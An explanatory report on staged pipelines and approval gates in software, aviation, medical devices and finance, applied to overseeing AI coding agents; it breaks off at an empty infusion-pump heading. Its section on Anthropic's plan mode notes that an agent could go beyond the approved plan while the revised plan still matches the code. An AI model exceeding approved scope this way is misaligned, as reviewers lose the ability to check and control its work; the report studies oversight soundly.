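# Staged delivery pipelines and validation gates as a model for overseeing AI coding agents

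## What is a staged delivery pipeline, and what does a gate do?

A staged delivery pipeline is a fixed series of stages that each software change passes through, with a check at the end of each stage. A stage is a bounded part of the work that ends in a defined output. A gate is the decision point after a stage, where the work advances, goes back for correction or stops. Engineers adopted this arrangement for large and risky systems, where a mistake usually costs far more to fix after release than soon after it happens. Many ordinary software teams now use a version of it, with programs doing much of the checking.

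### The four stages

Organisations divide the work differently, but most of it falls into four stages: analysis, planning, implementation and validation. For example, an online shop might want to stop charging customers twice when the payment page freezes and they press "Pay" again.

| Stage | Input | Output | Question at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | A request or a reported problem | Requirements and acceptance criteria | Is this the right problem, and could someone check that a solution solves it? |
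| Planning | The accepted requirements | A design, the parts of the code to change, the tests to run, a way to undo the change | Would this plan meet the criteria at a tolerable risk? |
| Implementation | The approved plan | Changed code, with its tests | Does the change follow the plan, and is it sound enough to test in full? |
| Validation | The finished software and the acceptance criteria | Test results and a record of the decision | Does the software meet the criteria, and does it solve the original problem? |

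The outputs are artefacts (documents, tests, code or records) that somebody can examine at the gate. *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a framework for software that AI agents write. Its gate conditions in successive phases include a signed requirements document, passing acceptance tests and a verified procedure for rolling back the release.

Acceptance criteria are the conditions, written before the work starts, that the result must meet. A vague one for the shop would be "the system should handle repeated payments gracefully". Two reasonable people could disagree about whether the finished program does that. A testable one would be "if two payment requests with the same order number arrive within 24 hours, the service charges the card once and returns the same receipt to both". Anyone can check the number of charges by sending two such requests. NASA's software engineering handbook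 calls for testable requirements before the main planning and building begin.

Suppose the programmer meets that criterion and every test passes, but the payment page creates a new order number each time the customer presses the button. If the customer presses it twice, the service receives what look like two separate orders and charges for both. The change has passed verification, the check against the written criteria, but failed validation, the check against the real need. The validation stage has to cover both, and validation is harder to automate because a test can only compare the software with what somebody thought to write down. Farley (2007) warned in *The Deployment Pipeline* that programmers' own small-scale tests can end up confirming that the team built what it had in mind, whether or not the business needed it.

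### What makes a gate work

A meeting at the end of a stage becomes a gate only when it has criteria that nobody can adjust to fit the result. The classic statement of this comes from IBM, where Fagan (1976) wrote in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* that a checkpoint without exit criteria is "too negotiable to be useful". Fagan counted a design as complete when each statement in it would turn into three to ten instructions of code, and code as ready for inspection once it first compiled without errors. Later practice added entry criteria, such as the "inspection entrance criteria" that NASA's handbook has authors meet before an inspection. Business gates can be just as definite. KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a guide to managing innovation projects, gives the example of a projected market growth rate of at least 6%.

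The decision also needs evidence beyond the author's word. Royce (1970), in *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*, demanded written design documents partly because they stop a designer from reporting "90-percent finished" month after month. The German government's process standard, *V-Modell XT*, likewise has a list of products for each decision gate that the project must submit in the state "finished". Higher management then decides whether the next part of the project may begin.

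Someone other than the author has to judge that evidence. Royce wanted a second party to read every piece of analysis and code. Fagan put a trained moderator in charge of each inspection, preferably from an unrelated project, and compared the results with those of walk-throughs, which are looser reviews that the material's author runs. In later testing, the inspected sample had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than the walk-through sample. Inspections also differed from walk-throughs in their checklists and follow-up, so the moderator cannot explain the whole difference. Fagan cautioned that IBM's figures would not represent every situation.

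Finally, a gate's "no" must have consequences. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* describes gates for developing new products of any kind, at which senior managers choose between go, kill, hold and recycle (send back for more work). These managers control the budget and staff for the next stage, so a project they turn down has no money or people to continue. Under Fagan's rule, the team inspected all the material again if more than five per cent of it had needed rework. The software in Farley's pipeline will not deploy a version that has failed its acceptance tests unless someone goes to considerable manual effort to bypass it. This matters under deadline pressure, which, as Fagan noted, tends to delay or eliminate inspections.

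### Where the idea came from

Royce is wrongly known as an advocate of the "waterfall", a single pass from requirements to release with no way back. His 1970 paper contains the famous diagram of seven boxes running downhill from system requirements to operations, but he called that way of working "risky" and said that it "invites failure". Testing comes near the end, and nobody can observe how fast the program really runs or how much storage it uses until then. If the program breaks a limit, the team must redesign it or change the requirements, and Royce expected overruns of up to 100 per cent.

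Royce recommended building a wholly new program twice. In a 30-month project, developers might spend 10 months on a pilot version, learn from it, and deliver the second version to the customer. Royce also wanted a preliminary design before detailed analysis, and formal commitments from the customer at several points before delivery. With these additions, Royce considered the staged approach "fundamentally sound". Royce therefore recommended stages and checks, with loops back. The misreading persists in Nguyen and Nguyen's historical review, which describes the feedback loops correctly but then credits Royce with "one-way sequencing" in a diagram caption.

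Kneuper (2018), in *Die geschichtliche Entwicklung des V-Modells*, finds building paired with checking before Royce, in a model that Herbert Benington presented in 1956. Barry Boehm arranged the sequence into the familiar V in 1979. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, the right arm runs back up through levels of testing, and each level of testing checks the work at the level opposite. Makers of safety-critical equipment adopted the model widely. Kneuper notes, however, that most V-shaped models include no check of the requirements themselves, so they would have no test designed to catch the shop's mistaken assumption about order numbers.

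Fagan's inspections, from the same decade, supplied some of the early measurements. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote an application of 4,439 statements, and inspections found 82% of all the errors ever found in it. Unit testing found the rest, and no more appeared in acceptance testing or six months of use. This was one small program, but the result supports the economic case for early gates, since Fagan put the cost of late repairs at 10 to 100 times that of early ones.

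Cooper brought gates to product development in general, and the term "Stage-Gate" first appeared in print in 1988. The logic is that of a poker player who raises the bet only as more cards turn up: each gate releases more money, and each stage should have produced better information to justify it. Cooper too insists that the process is "anything but linear" in practice. (Cooper's company sells the method, so its claims of shorter development times deserve some caution.)

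Software teams later automated many of the gates. Continuous Delivery's *Patterns*, a guide by one of the people who built the early automated pipelines, describes a 2005 project whose first deployment to live use took a weekend. The team cut this to under an hour by scripting it. When checking and deployment take little effort, a team can release small changes often, and a small change is easier to diagnose when it goes wrong. Royce and Fagan, in the older tradition, put their effort into finding errors before delivery, whereas the continuous delivery school accepts that some will get through and also works on recovering quickly.

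### One change in a modern repository

At the online shop, a programmer starts fixing the double charge by creating a branch, a separate copy of the code where edits affect nobody else. When the fix is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which shows the proposed changes line by line against the existing code, with a description and room for comments.

Opening a pull request starts the first automated checks. A server builds the software and runs the quick tests, which should take only a few minutes because the programmer is waiting for the result. In Farley's 2007 pipeline, these checks ran after the programmer had committed the change to the repository. With a pull request, they run before the merge, which adds the change to the shared version of the code. A colleague also reviews the change before the merge and either approves it or asks for corrections.

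Branch protection makes this binding through repository settings that block a merge until the named approvals and checks are present. On GitHub, a widely used code host, authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and a team can choose to cancel an approval when new code is added after it. Without that cancellation, a reviewer might approve one version and the author merge another. Administrators can often exempt themselves or others from the rules, so the strength of the gate depends partly on who is exempt.

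After the merge, the pipeline builds the software into a package once and carries that same package through every later stage. Farley's reason is that a fresh build might use a different compiler or library, and the earlier test results would then be for a different program. The package goes through acceptance tests, which exercise the system from end to end, and perhaps performance tests or a user trial.

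In many teams, a person makes the final decision by choosing a version that has passed the gates and deploying it. Under continuous deployment, as O'Reilly's *Continuous Deployment* describes it, every merge to the main branch goes live automatically if it passes all the gates. In such a team, the approval on the pull request may be the last human decision before the change reaches customers.

Even then, the release need not reach everyone at once. In a staged release, the shop might give the new payment code to one customer in a hundred, watch for errors and complaints, and widen the share if all goes well. A feature toggle, a switch inside the program, lets the team install code without turning it on. Blue-green deployment keeps two copies of the live system and moves traffic from the old to the new. If trouble appears, the team can move the traffic back, which is called a rollback. On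 the 2005 project, this interrupted service for less than a second. A rollback restores the old software but does not refund a customer whom the new software has charged twice.

### Coding agents

A person wrote the code in everything described so far. A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and works through a task over many steps. Nguyen and Nguyen describe the assistants of 2021 to 2024 as a form of autocomplete that left design decisions to people. They place the shift to agents that build whole features from a written specification in 2025 and 2026. Given the complaint about double charges, an agent can search the code for the cause, draft a plan, write the fix, run the tests, try again after a failure and open the pull request. Companies now run agents through the same four stages, with human review between them.

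The gates, however, were developed for human authors and rest partly on an assumption about speed. In *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, a review of 23 studies, Alenezi (2026) argues that process models from waterfall to agile treat writing code as the slow part of the job, and identifies verification as the new bottleneck. In Fagan's older figures, an inspection team of about four people covered some 150 lines of operating-system code an hour, in at most two two-hour sessions a day, for a maximum of about 600 lines a day.

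Other assumptions concern the author. Fagan expected programmers to learn from each inspection which errors they were prone to, and to make fewer of them later in the same project. Farley expected developers to keep watching a change after it passed the first gate, and to repair it if it failed a later one. The rule that a second party must check the work assumes that the two parties think independently. With agents, one model may draft the acceptance criteria, plan, code and tests, and a second copy of that model may write the review.

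A gate controls whether a stage's output moves forward, but it doesn't control what the author does while producing that output. Human programmers also run commands between gates, some of them dangerous, and employers have relied on training, limited access rights and the programmer's own judgement to prevent harm.

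## What do regulated industries require before software changes, and does it work?

Aviation authorities, medical regulators and financial auditors all expect companies to control changes to their software. Their rules vary mainly with the harm a bad change could do. A fault in flight-control software can kill everyone on board, whereas a failed change at a bank more often locks customers out of their accounts for a few hours. Aviation has the most detailed rules, while finance has the best figures on results, partly because banks change their software often.

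### Aviation

The central standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which dates from 2011. Its American publisher, RTCA, lists it as the current version in *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lets a manufacturer use DO-178C to show that its software meets the airworthiness regulations. The manufacturer may propose another method, but if it uses DO-178C, it must follow the circular in every respect that applies. EASA's *AMC 20-115D*, the European equivalent, closely matches the circular.

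DO-178C has five software levels, based on how a software failure could affect the aircraft. A safety assessment of the whole system sets the level, so the programmers cannot pick an easier one.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
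| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount of the code |

An objective is a result that the developer must demonstrate, for instance that the source code complies with the design. Some objectives require independence, which means that someone other than an item's author, or a tool that does an equivalent check, must verify the item. Moving from Level C to Level A adds only nine objectives but raises the number that require independence by 25. The most dangerous software therefore goes through many of the same checks as moderately dangerous software, and the main difference is that more of them must be independent.

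The last column of the table concerns test coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose an aircraft should deploy its thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, but the programmer has written "or" instead of "and". A test with both conditions true executes the statement, which is enough for Level C. A second test with both conditions false produces the other outcome, which is enough for Level B. The program behaves correctly in both tests, so they miss the mistake. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. When a tester sets the lever to "pulled" with the wheels in the air, the faulty program deploys the reversers, which reveals the mistake. A decision with *n* conditions usually needs about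 *n* + 1 such tests, far fewer than the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations.

Engineers have to write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run. If the tests don't run some of the code, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or somebody has added code that nobody asked for. For traceability, developers also keep links in both directions between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so an inspector can start from any line of code and find out why it exists. The project's plans also contain "transition criteria", which act as gates by setting the conditions that must hold before work may pass from one process to the next.

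When a manufacturer wants to modify approved software, the FAA calls for a change impact analysis. Engineers identify the changes, work out what else in the software they could affect, and decide what to verify again. They then do that verification and summarise the results in a document for the regulator. If auditors have found weaknesses in the process used to develop the old software, the manufacturer should correct the process before changing the code. The FAA also expects an approved process for configuration data, which are settings files that change what a program does without changing the program itself.

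Engineers who verify everything a code generator produces have a good chance of catching its mistakes. If they want to skip that work, they must first qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that they can rely on it. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to do this at five tool qualification levels (TQLs). A tool that writes Level A software needs TQL-1, the strictest, and one that writes Level D software needs TQL-4. A tool that only checks code can miss an error but cannot introduce one, so it usually needs only TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 if the software is Level A or B and the manufacturer also uses the tool's results to justify skipping other work. If a tool or its operating environment changes, the manufacturer has to analyse the effects and may need to verify the tool again.

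### Medical devices

Makers of medical software generally follow IEC 62304, an international standard for the software life cycle. As amended in 2015, it has three safety classes. Software belongs in Class A if its failure cannot create an unacceptable risk, after allowing for protections outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on a pump. It belongs in Class B if the possible injury is not serious, and in Class C if a failure could cause serious injury or death. Only Class C requires developers to write and verify a detailed design of each unit of code.

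In the United States, many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. When the maker later changes the software, it decides for itself whether to submit again. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how it should decide. The FDA treats every modification as a design change, even if the company calls it a bug fix, a patch or a tweak. The company has to review, approve and record each change even if it submits nothing, and an FDA investigator can ask to see the records.

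The manufacturer assesses whether a change needs a new submission to the FDA. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only brings the device back to its cleared specification, likely does not. Any other change likely does if it could create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, if it requires a new safeguard against such harm, or if it could significantly affect the device's clinical performance. When a new submission is needed, the manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA has cleared it.

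A company that decides for itself whether a software change needs FDA review has an incentive to decide that it doesn't, and several of the FDA's principles limit this. The company must compare each new version with the last version the FDA cleared, so it cannot avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. Passing tests can confirm a decision not to submit a change, but they cannot reverse a finding that the change could significantly affect safety. The company also cannot dismiss a severe hazard by guessing that it is improbable. Software faults are systematic (the same conditions cause the same failure every time), so the usual statistical methods do not give a probability. If the company cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, it must rate the risk on severity alone.

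The FDA has since replaced the quality regulation behind this guidance. The new rule took effect in February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, which the FDA considers substantially similar to the old requirements. Under the old regulation, manufacturers had to validate any process whose results they could not fully verify afterwards, which is the same reasoning behind tool qualification in aviation.

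AI software did not fit easily into this scheme because manufacturers want to retrain models as new data come in, and each significant retraining could require another submission. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends a plan with three parts.

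For example, the maker of a program that marks suspected tumours in scans might expect to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The description of modifications specifies the retraining and the expected performance. The modification protocol sets out the data, training method, tests and acceptance criteria. The impact assessment compares the benefits with the risks, such as the risk that retraining might improve results on the new scanner but worsen them on the old ones. The FDA wants test data that was not used in training, generally from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. If the retrained model doesn't meet the acceptance criteria, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

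A predetermined plan lets one FDA approval cover many releases, but only if the company can state beforehand what will change and which measurement would count as success. According to Healthcare Dive, the agency has already authorised plans in all three of its main review pathways. The plan covers only the changes it describes, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission. A company that departs from its plan will generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can seize the products or sue to stop sales.

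### Finance

Financial rules focus more on who may release software than on how programmers build it. Separation of duties means that nobody may both make a change and approve it. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from a long-running research programme on software delivery, describes this as a common regulatory requirement. It guards against fraud as well as error, since a programmer who could release code alone could also divert payments. Teams can satisfy the requirement with branch protection and a colleague's approval on the pull request.

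Traditionally, a committee called a change advisory board assesses, authorises and schedules changes to live systems. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, defines a "major" change as one with high risk or high impact. Such a change usually needs approval from both management and the board. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, goes through a faster version of the process.

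Companies that supply software to banks and other businesses often have to produce a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses their controls. The criterion for changes, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve its changes, among other steps, "to meet its objectives" (quoted in Kirkpatrick, *SOC 2 Academy*, 2019). It covers infrastructure, data and procedures as well as software. Hicomply (2023) adds that the company needs a process for emergency changes. A "Type II" report, according to Accenture, typically covers six to twelve months of operation, so the auditor can examine how the company handled real changes.

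SOC 2 is not a law, and CC8.1 does not specify how much testing is enough or how closely an approver must read. The company writes its own procedure, and the auditor looks for evidence that people followed it. In principle, a company whose reviewers approve everything after a glance could still produce a complete set of approvals.

### What the three industries have in common

Under the different vocabularies, the three industries use the same six parts.

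| Part | Aviation | Medical devices | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk class | Levels A to E, by effect on the aircraft | Classes A to C, by possible injury | Normal, major or emergency change |
| Impact analysis | Change impact analysis, which settles what to verify again | Risk assessment against the last cleared device | Review by technical and business experts |
| Independent check | A person or tool other than the author verifies the item | FDA review of significant changes, company review of the rest | A colleague or a board examines the proposal |
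| Traceable evidence | Links between requirements, code and tests | Change records open to FDA investigators | Tickets, test results and approvals |
| Named approver | The certifying authority | The FDA, or a reviewer inside the company | The board, a manager or a colleague |
| Way back | Reloading the earlier approved version on the ground | Correction or recall | A tested rollback plan |

Regulated industries differ most in how easily they can undo a software change. The FAA wants safeguards that prevent anyone from loading software by accident during flight, so a crew cannot just go back to the previous version if something goes wrong. Nearly all the protection against faulty software therefore has to come from checks before release. A bank can often restore its old software within minutes, so it can reasonably accept more risk when approving a release.

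Independent checks also differ in what they examine. In aviation, a second person examines the code, the design or the test itself. A change advisory board usually examines a proposal containing a description of the change, a risk rating, a summary of the tests and a date. Its members may have no practical way to find a mistake in the code, which affects how far the evidence on boards applies to other kinds of gate.

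### Did approval gates reduce failures?

The FCA began its review after a series of large IT failures at financial firms. It collected figures from 23 firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurance) and analysed more than a million changes that firms made to live systems in 2019.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
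| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

These rates are approximate because the FCA counts 13,767 incidents in one place, which would be 1.6% of about 860,000 changes, and nearly 20,000 in another, perhaps because four additional firms supplied complete logs. Either way, failed changes did substantial harm. Changes caused 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity, but only 7.4% of those that customers could notice.

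Major changes caused incidents at more than twice the overall rate, even though they generally received more scrutiny. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA concluded that this raised questions about the boards' value as assurance. It suggested that many of them act more like "flight control", preventing changes from interfering with each other.

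Major changes are riskier to begin with, so these figures don't prove that boards do nothing, just as a higher death rate in intensive care than on ordinary wards doesn't prove that intensive care is useless. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller pieces. Judging the boards would require knowing how often the same changes would have failed without them.

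The approval rate doesn't show whether review boards prevent incidents either, because the FCA's figures are consistent with both a large effect and none. If a board receives 100 major changes and rejects ten, 3.8% of the 90 that go ahead, or about three, cause an incident. If all ten rejected changes would have caused incidents, the board has cut the incident rate from about 13% to 3.8%. If the rejected changes were no riskier than the rest, it has not reduced the rate at all.

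A board can also affect proposals before it meets. An engineer who knows that the board will ask for a rollback plan may write one in advance, and a manager may withdraw a weak proposal to avoid embarrassment. A board might therefore reject nothing because everybody prepares for it. To tell this apart from rubber-stamping, a firm could count the proposals that people withdrew or altered because of the board. It could also submit some deliberately flawed proposals unannounced and see how many the board catches.

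The workload somewhat supports the sceptical reading. Sixty-eight thousand major changes across 23 firms comes to almost 3,000 per firm in a year, or about 57 a week. A single board meeting for two hours every week would have roughly two minutes per change. Large firms may well run several boards, and members can read the papers beforehand, but this is still much faster than the slow reading in Fagan's inspections. Two minutes may be enough to catch a scheduling conflict, such as two teams planning to work on the same database on the same night, and that is useful.

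Firms speed up or shorten some of the usual checks for emergency changes, yet these changes caused new incidents at a rate of 1.5%, slightly below the rate for all changes. The usual checks may add little, or people may be more careful in an emergency. The FCA also points out that if an emergency change fails, staff may record the failure under the incident that is already open, which could make the rate look lower than it is.

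### Does outside approval do harm?

DORA goes further than the FCA. In research for its 2019 *State of DevOps Report*, it found that teams that needed approval from outside the team, whether from a board or a senior manager, had worse software delivery performance. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which affect more of the system at once, so more can go wrong. It reports that its data supported this hypothesis. DORA recommends that a colleague review changes during development, with automated tests and monitoring, and that the board coordinate teams and handle larger business decisions.

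The consultancy Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports that companies that sent every change to a board had no better availability or failure rates than others. This result provides little evidence about boards that review only the dangerous changes.

Both findings are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. DORA warns that organisations often respond to instability by adding approvals, so surveys would tend to show heavy approval processes alongside fragile systems even if the approvals did no harm. The approvals might even help. If boards brought troubled companies down to the average failure rate, a survey would show no difference between companies with and without boards. DORA also relies largely on questionnaires in which people estimate their own teams' performance.

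The FCA's evidence supports part of DORA's case. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had better results, as did firms that used more automation. But firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old also had proportionally fewer incidents, so the evidence does not support abandoning formal control. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps (the close combination of development and operations that DORA studies) had slightly more failures, although the FCA thought the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Johnston (2021), in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, took the review as a sign that finance must rethink change management. Johnston was writing for Kosli, which sells compliance automation software, and the FCA's own conclusions are more cautious.

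The evidence for inspection is more direct than the evidence for committee approval. Fagan's inspectors read the work itself, and he counted the errors they found, so his results do not depend on comparing one company's failure rate with another's. However, the 82% of errors that inspections caught at Aetna is a share of known errors only, and it gives trivial errors the same weight as dangerous ones.

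This kind of comparison is hard to make in aviation, because a manufacturer cannot certify an airliner without some equivalent process. There is fairly good evidence that a second person who reads a modest amount of human-written code will find many of its errors. The evidence on whether having a committee approve a finished change reduces failures is weak either way. DORA's recommendation of early review by a colleague is consistent with Fagan's results, although a quick look at a pull request is much less thorough than a formal inspection.

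### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world (The Hacker News, 2024). The company's own account explains in unusual detail how the fault reached customers despite testing, an automated gate and a history of successful releases.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company ran automated and manual tests on new sensor code, then released it in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out "rapid response content", files that define which behaviour the sensor looks for. It checked each of these files with a program called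 the Content Validator but did not stage their release.

CrowdStrike introduced the fault in February with a new version of its sensor. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definitions file listed 21 input fields for a new type of content, while the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no failures for five months. CrowdStrike's twelve automated test cases all had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st field, so they never made the sensor try to read the missing input. The new type passed a stress test on 5 March. In March and April, CrowdStrike released four pieces of content that used the new type, and they worked as intended.

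One of the two pieces released on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. The Content Validator passed it because it was also built for 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to get the 21st value, it read beyond the end of its list. The code had no check to stop this, and because the sensor runs in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many of those that had already crashed had to be repaired by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July.

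The validator was separate from the people who wrote the content, but it depended on a definitions file that contained the wrong number. By comparing each file with those definitions, it could confirm that the content matched the specification, but it could not detect that the specification did not match the sensor. Loading the content into a real sensor before release would have tested that, and CrowdStrike has since added such tests for every new piece of content. In aviation, a tool whose approval allowed engineers to skip other checks would have needed qualification, although a qualification based on the same mistaken definition might also have missed the fault.

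CrowdStrike said it was confident in the July release because of the stress test in March, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful deployments. None of these was evidence that the system could handle the 21st field, which no earlier release had used. The earlier deployments showed only that it could handle the conditions it had already met.

CrowdStrike stressed that the content was configuration data and "not code", which is technically accurate. The files did need a faster route, since they respond to new attacks and a slow release leaves customers exposed. But CrowdStrike used the distinction between code and data to decide which updates to stage, and that distinction had little to do with how much damage an update could cause. The FAA's rules cover configuration data for this reason, and the FDA does not let a manufacturer avoid scrutiny by calling a change minor. Customers'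 own gates could not help much either, because the option to stay a version behind applied to the sensor and not to its content. A bank's change advisory board therefore could not delay the file. Three years earlier, the FCA had found that most firms in its review did not effectively track changes by outside suppliers.

A staged release would have limited the damage even if nobody had suspected the fault. The computers crashed at the first relevant event after they received the file, so a small initial group would probably have failed quickly enough for CrowdStrike to stop the release. A staged release can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, but only if they cause a failure that somebody notices in time. A fault that slowly corrupted data might have passed through every stage. CrowdStrike now sends new content to successively larger groups of computers, waiting after each step,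 and lets customers choose when and where to receive it.

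## How is an agent's work divided into stages, and does it keep to the approved plan?

CrowdStrike's validator passed a faulty file because it relied on an incorrect written definition. A coding agent that builds from a written specification has the same weakness, since a mistake in the specification will probably end up in the code. Reviewers also need a plan written beforehand to tell whether the agent kept to it. Most current systems therefore call for several short documents, which a person must approve before the agent changes any code.

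### From simulated companies to written specifications

The first systems to stage agents' work imitated a software company. In 2023, two research groups released MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which copies of a language model played roles such as product manager, architect, programmer and tester. Each role passed its output to the next. In MetaGPT, the product manager wrote a requirements document for the architect, who wrote a design for the engineers. By default, a person typed in a short idea and received a finished program, and nobody decided in between whether the work should continue.

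Newer systems keep the documents and put a person between the stages. In this practice, called specification-driven development, developers and agents write down what the software should do, and the agent works from that document instead of from a chat. Piskala (2026) distinguishes three levels in *Spec-Driven Development*. In "spec-first" work, the specification guides the first version and the team may then abandon it. In "spec-anchored" work, the team keeps it up to date alongside the code. In "spec-as-source" work, people edit only the specification and regenerate the code from it. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes Piskala's workflow as four phases (specify, plan, implement and validate) with automated checks between them. Human teams use practically the same four stages.

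The practice spread quickly. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in more than 73,000 public repositories, and developers added 92% of those files in 2026. The table compares three popular tools with Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to the software development life cycle (SDLC) for companies that use the coding agent Claude Code.

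| System | Documents | Who approves them | What the agent then receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Spec Kit | A specification, a technical plan and a task list for each change | The developer, who starts each step with a separate command | The task list, with the other documents as background |
| Amazon Kiro | Requirements, a design and a task list for each feature | The developer, after each document | The tasks, with the requirements and design as background |
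| BMAD Method | A requirements document, an architecture document and small "stories" drawn from them | The user, who writes them together with agents in roles such as analyst and architect | One story at a time, with the background it needs |
| Anthropic's playbook | A statement of intent, a specification and a plan | A product owner approves the first two, and an engineer approves the plan | The approved plan and permission to edit files |

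In Anthropic's version, the product owner, who is responsible for what the product should do, first checks a one-page statement of the problem, the desired outcome and the constraints. The agent turns this into a specification and flags anything it could not reconcile, such as conflicting company policies. The engineer then has the agent draft a plan that lists the files to change, the order of work, the risks and the tests that will prove the result. Anthropic advises revising the plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could carry it out. For riskier changes, a technical lead or architect approves the plan.

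Claude Code has a "plan mode" in which the agent can read the code but cannot edit it until the engineer accepts the plan. Later, a review compares the finished change with the plan. But Anthropic also recommends updating the plan in the same commit as any work that departs from it. This keeps the record accurate, but the plan and the code can then match even when the agent has gone beyond what the engineer approved. To catch this, a reviewer would have to compare the code with the approved version of the plan, not the latest one.

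### A mortgage lender's version

CMG Financial began an invitation-only pilot with coding agents in September 2025. In *Building an Agentic SDLC in a Regulated Enterprise*, Holland, the company's head of technology, describes it as a top-10 retail mortgage lender. The company's process has six gates: intake, requirements, design, development, user acceptance testing and release. The document each stage produces is the binding input for the next.

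A product owner describes a feature in ordinary language, and the agent rewrites it as acceptance criteria in "Given/When/Then" form (a starting situation, an event and the expected result). A second agent looks for vague or untestable wording. An engineer then reads every criterion in full and either accepts the request or returns it to the product owner with comments. Holland explains in *The Daily Development Cycle* that the agent next drafts a test plan and then an implementation plan. The engineer approves both before the agent writes code. Finally, the agent checks each criterion on the running system and attaches the results, with screenshots, to the pull request for a human reviewer.

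Some work skips the product owner's review. In *What Enterprise Agentic Coding Actually Requires*, Holland describes "tasks", which engineers create for maintenance, infrastructure and similar jobs, and which the system marks as accepted immediately. That may be sensible for routine upkeep, but it means that whether the product owner reviews the work depends on how an engineer classifies it. CrowdStrike's separate route for content updates depended on a similar classification.

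On one new project, the median time to complete a request fell from 55 hours to 1.3 hours within two weeks. Holland attributes this to clearer requirements, not to faster AI. The clock ran from when an engineer accepted the request until the pull request was ready, so the figure excludes the time people spent writing the requirements and reviewing the result. If the team moved its discussions to before acceptance, the figure would fall even if the whole job took just as long. It also doesn't measure defects. Holland acknowledges that most of the company's code is older, that progress there is harder to measure, and that the company's methods for testing AI-written code are still developing.

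### Which stages have researchers studied in companies?

Formal studies of agents inside companies are scarce. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature since 2023 and found 92 studies in which researchers built and tried out an agent system for software work, only 13 of them in an industrial setting.

| Part of the life cycle | Industrial studies | Academic studies |
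|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | 0 | 7 |
| Design and architecture | 1 | 2 |
| Project management | 1 | 2 |
| Coding | 0 | 12 |
| Testing and quality assurance | 5 | 13 |
| Deployment and operations | 2 | 12 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 19 |
| Several phases | 4 | 11 |

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues argue that companies adopt agents first where a machine can check the output. An agent can try again when a test fails, but it gets no comparable signal when a requirement is mistaken. This argument is plausible, but 13 studies are limited evidence, and coding doesn't fit the pattern well, since programs are easy to run and test, yet the review found no industrial study of coding. The reviewers suggest that large, old codebases, with their undocumented constraints, are harder for agents than benchmarks.

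The counts also reflect published research more than company practice. The review left out company blogs and reports, so it would not include Holland's account, in which AI writes most of the code. This gap matters more for requirements, because everything later in the pipeline depends on the analysis gate, and almost nobody has published a careful study of how agents perform there in real companies.

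### A worked example: the infusion pump

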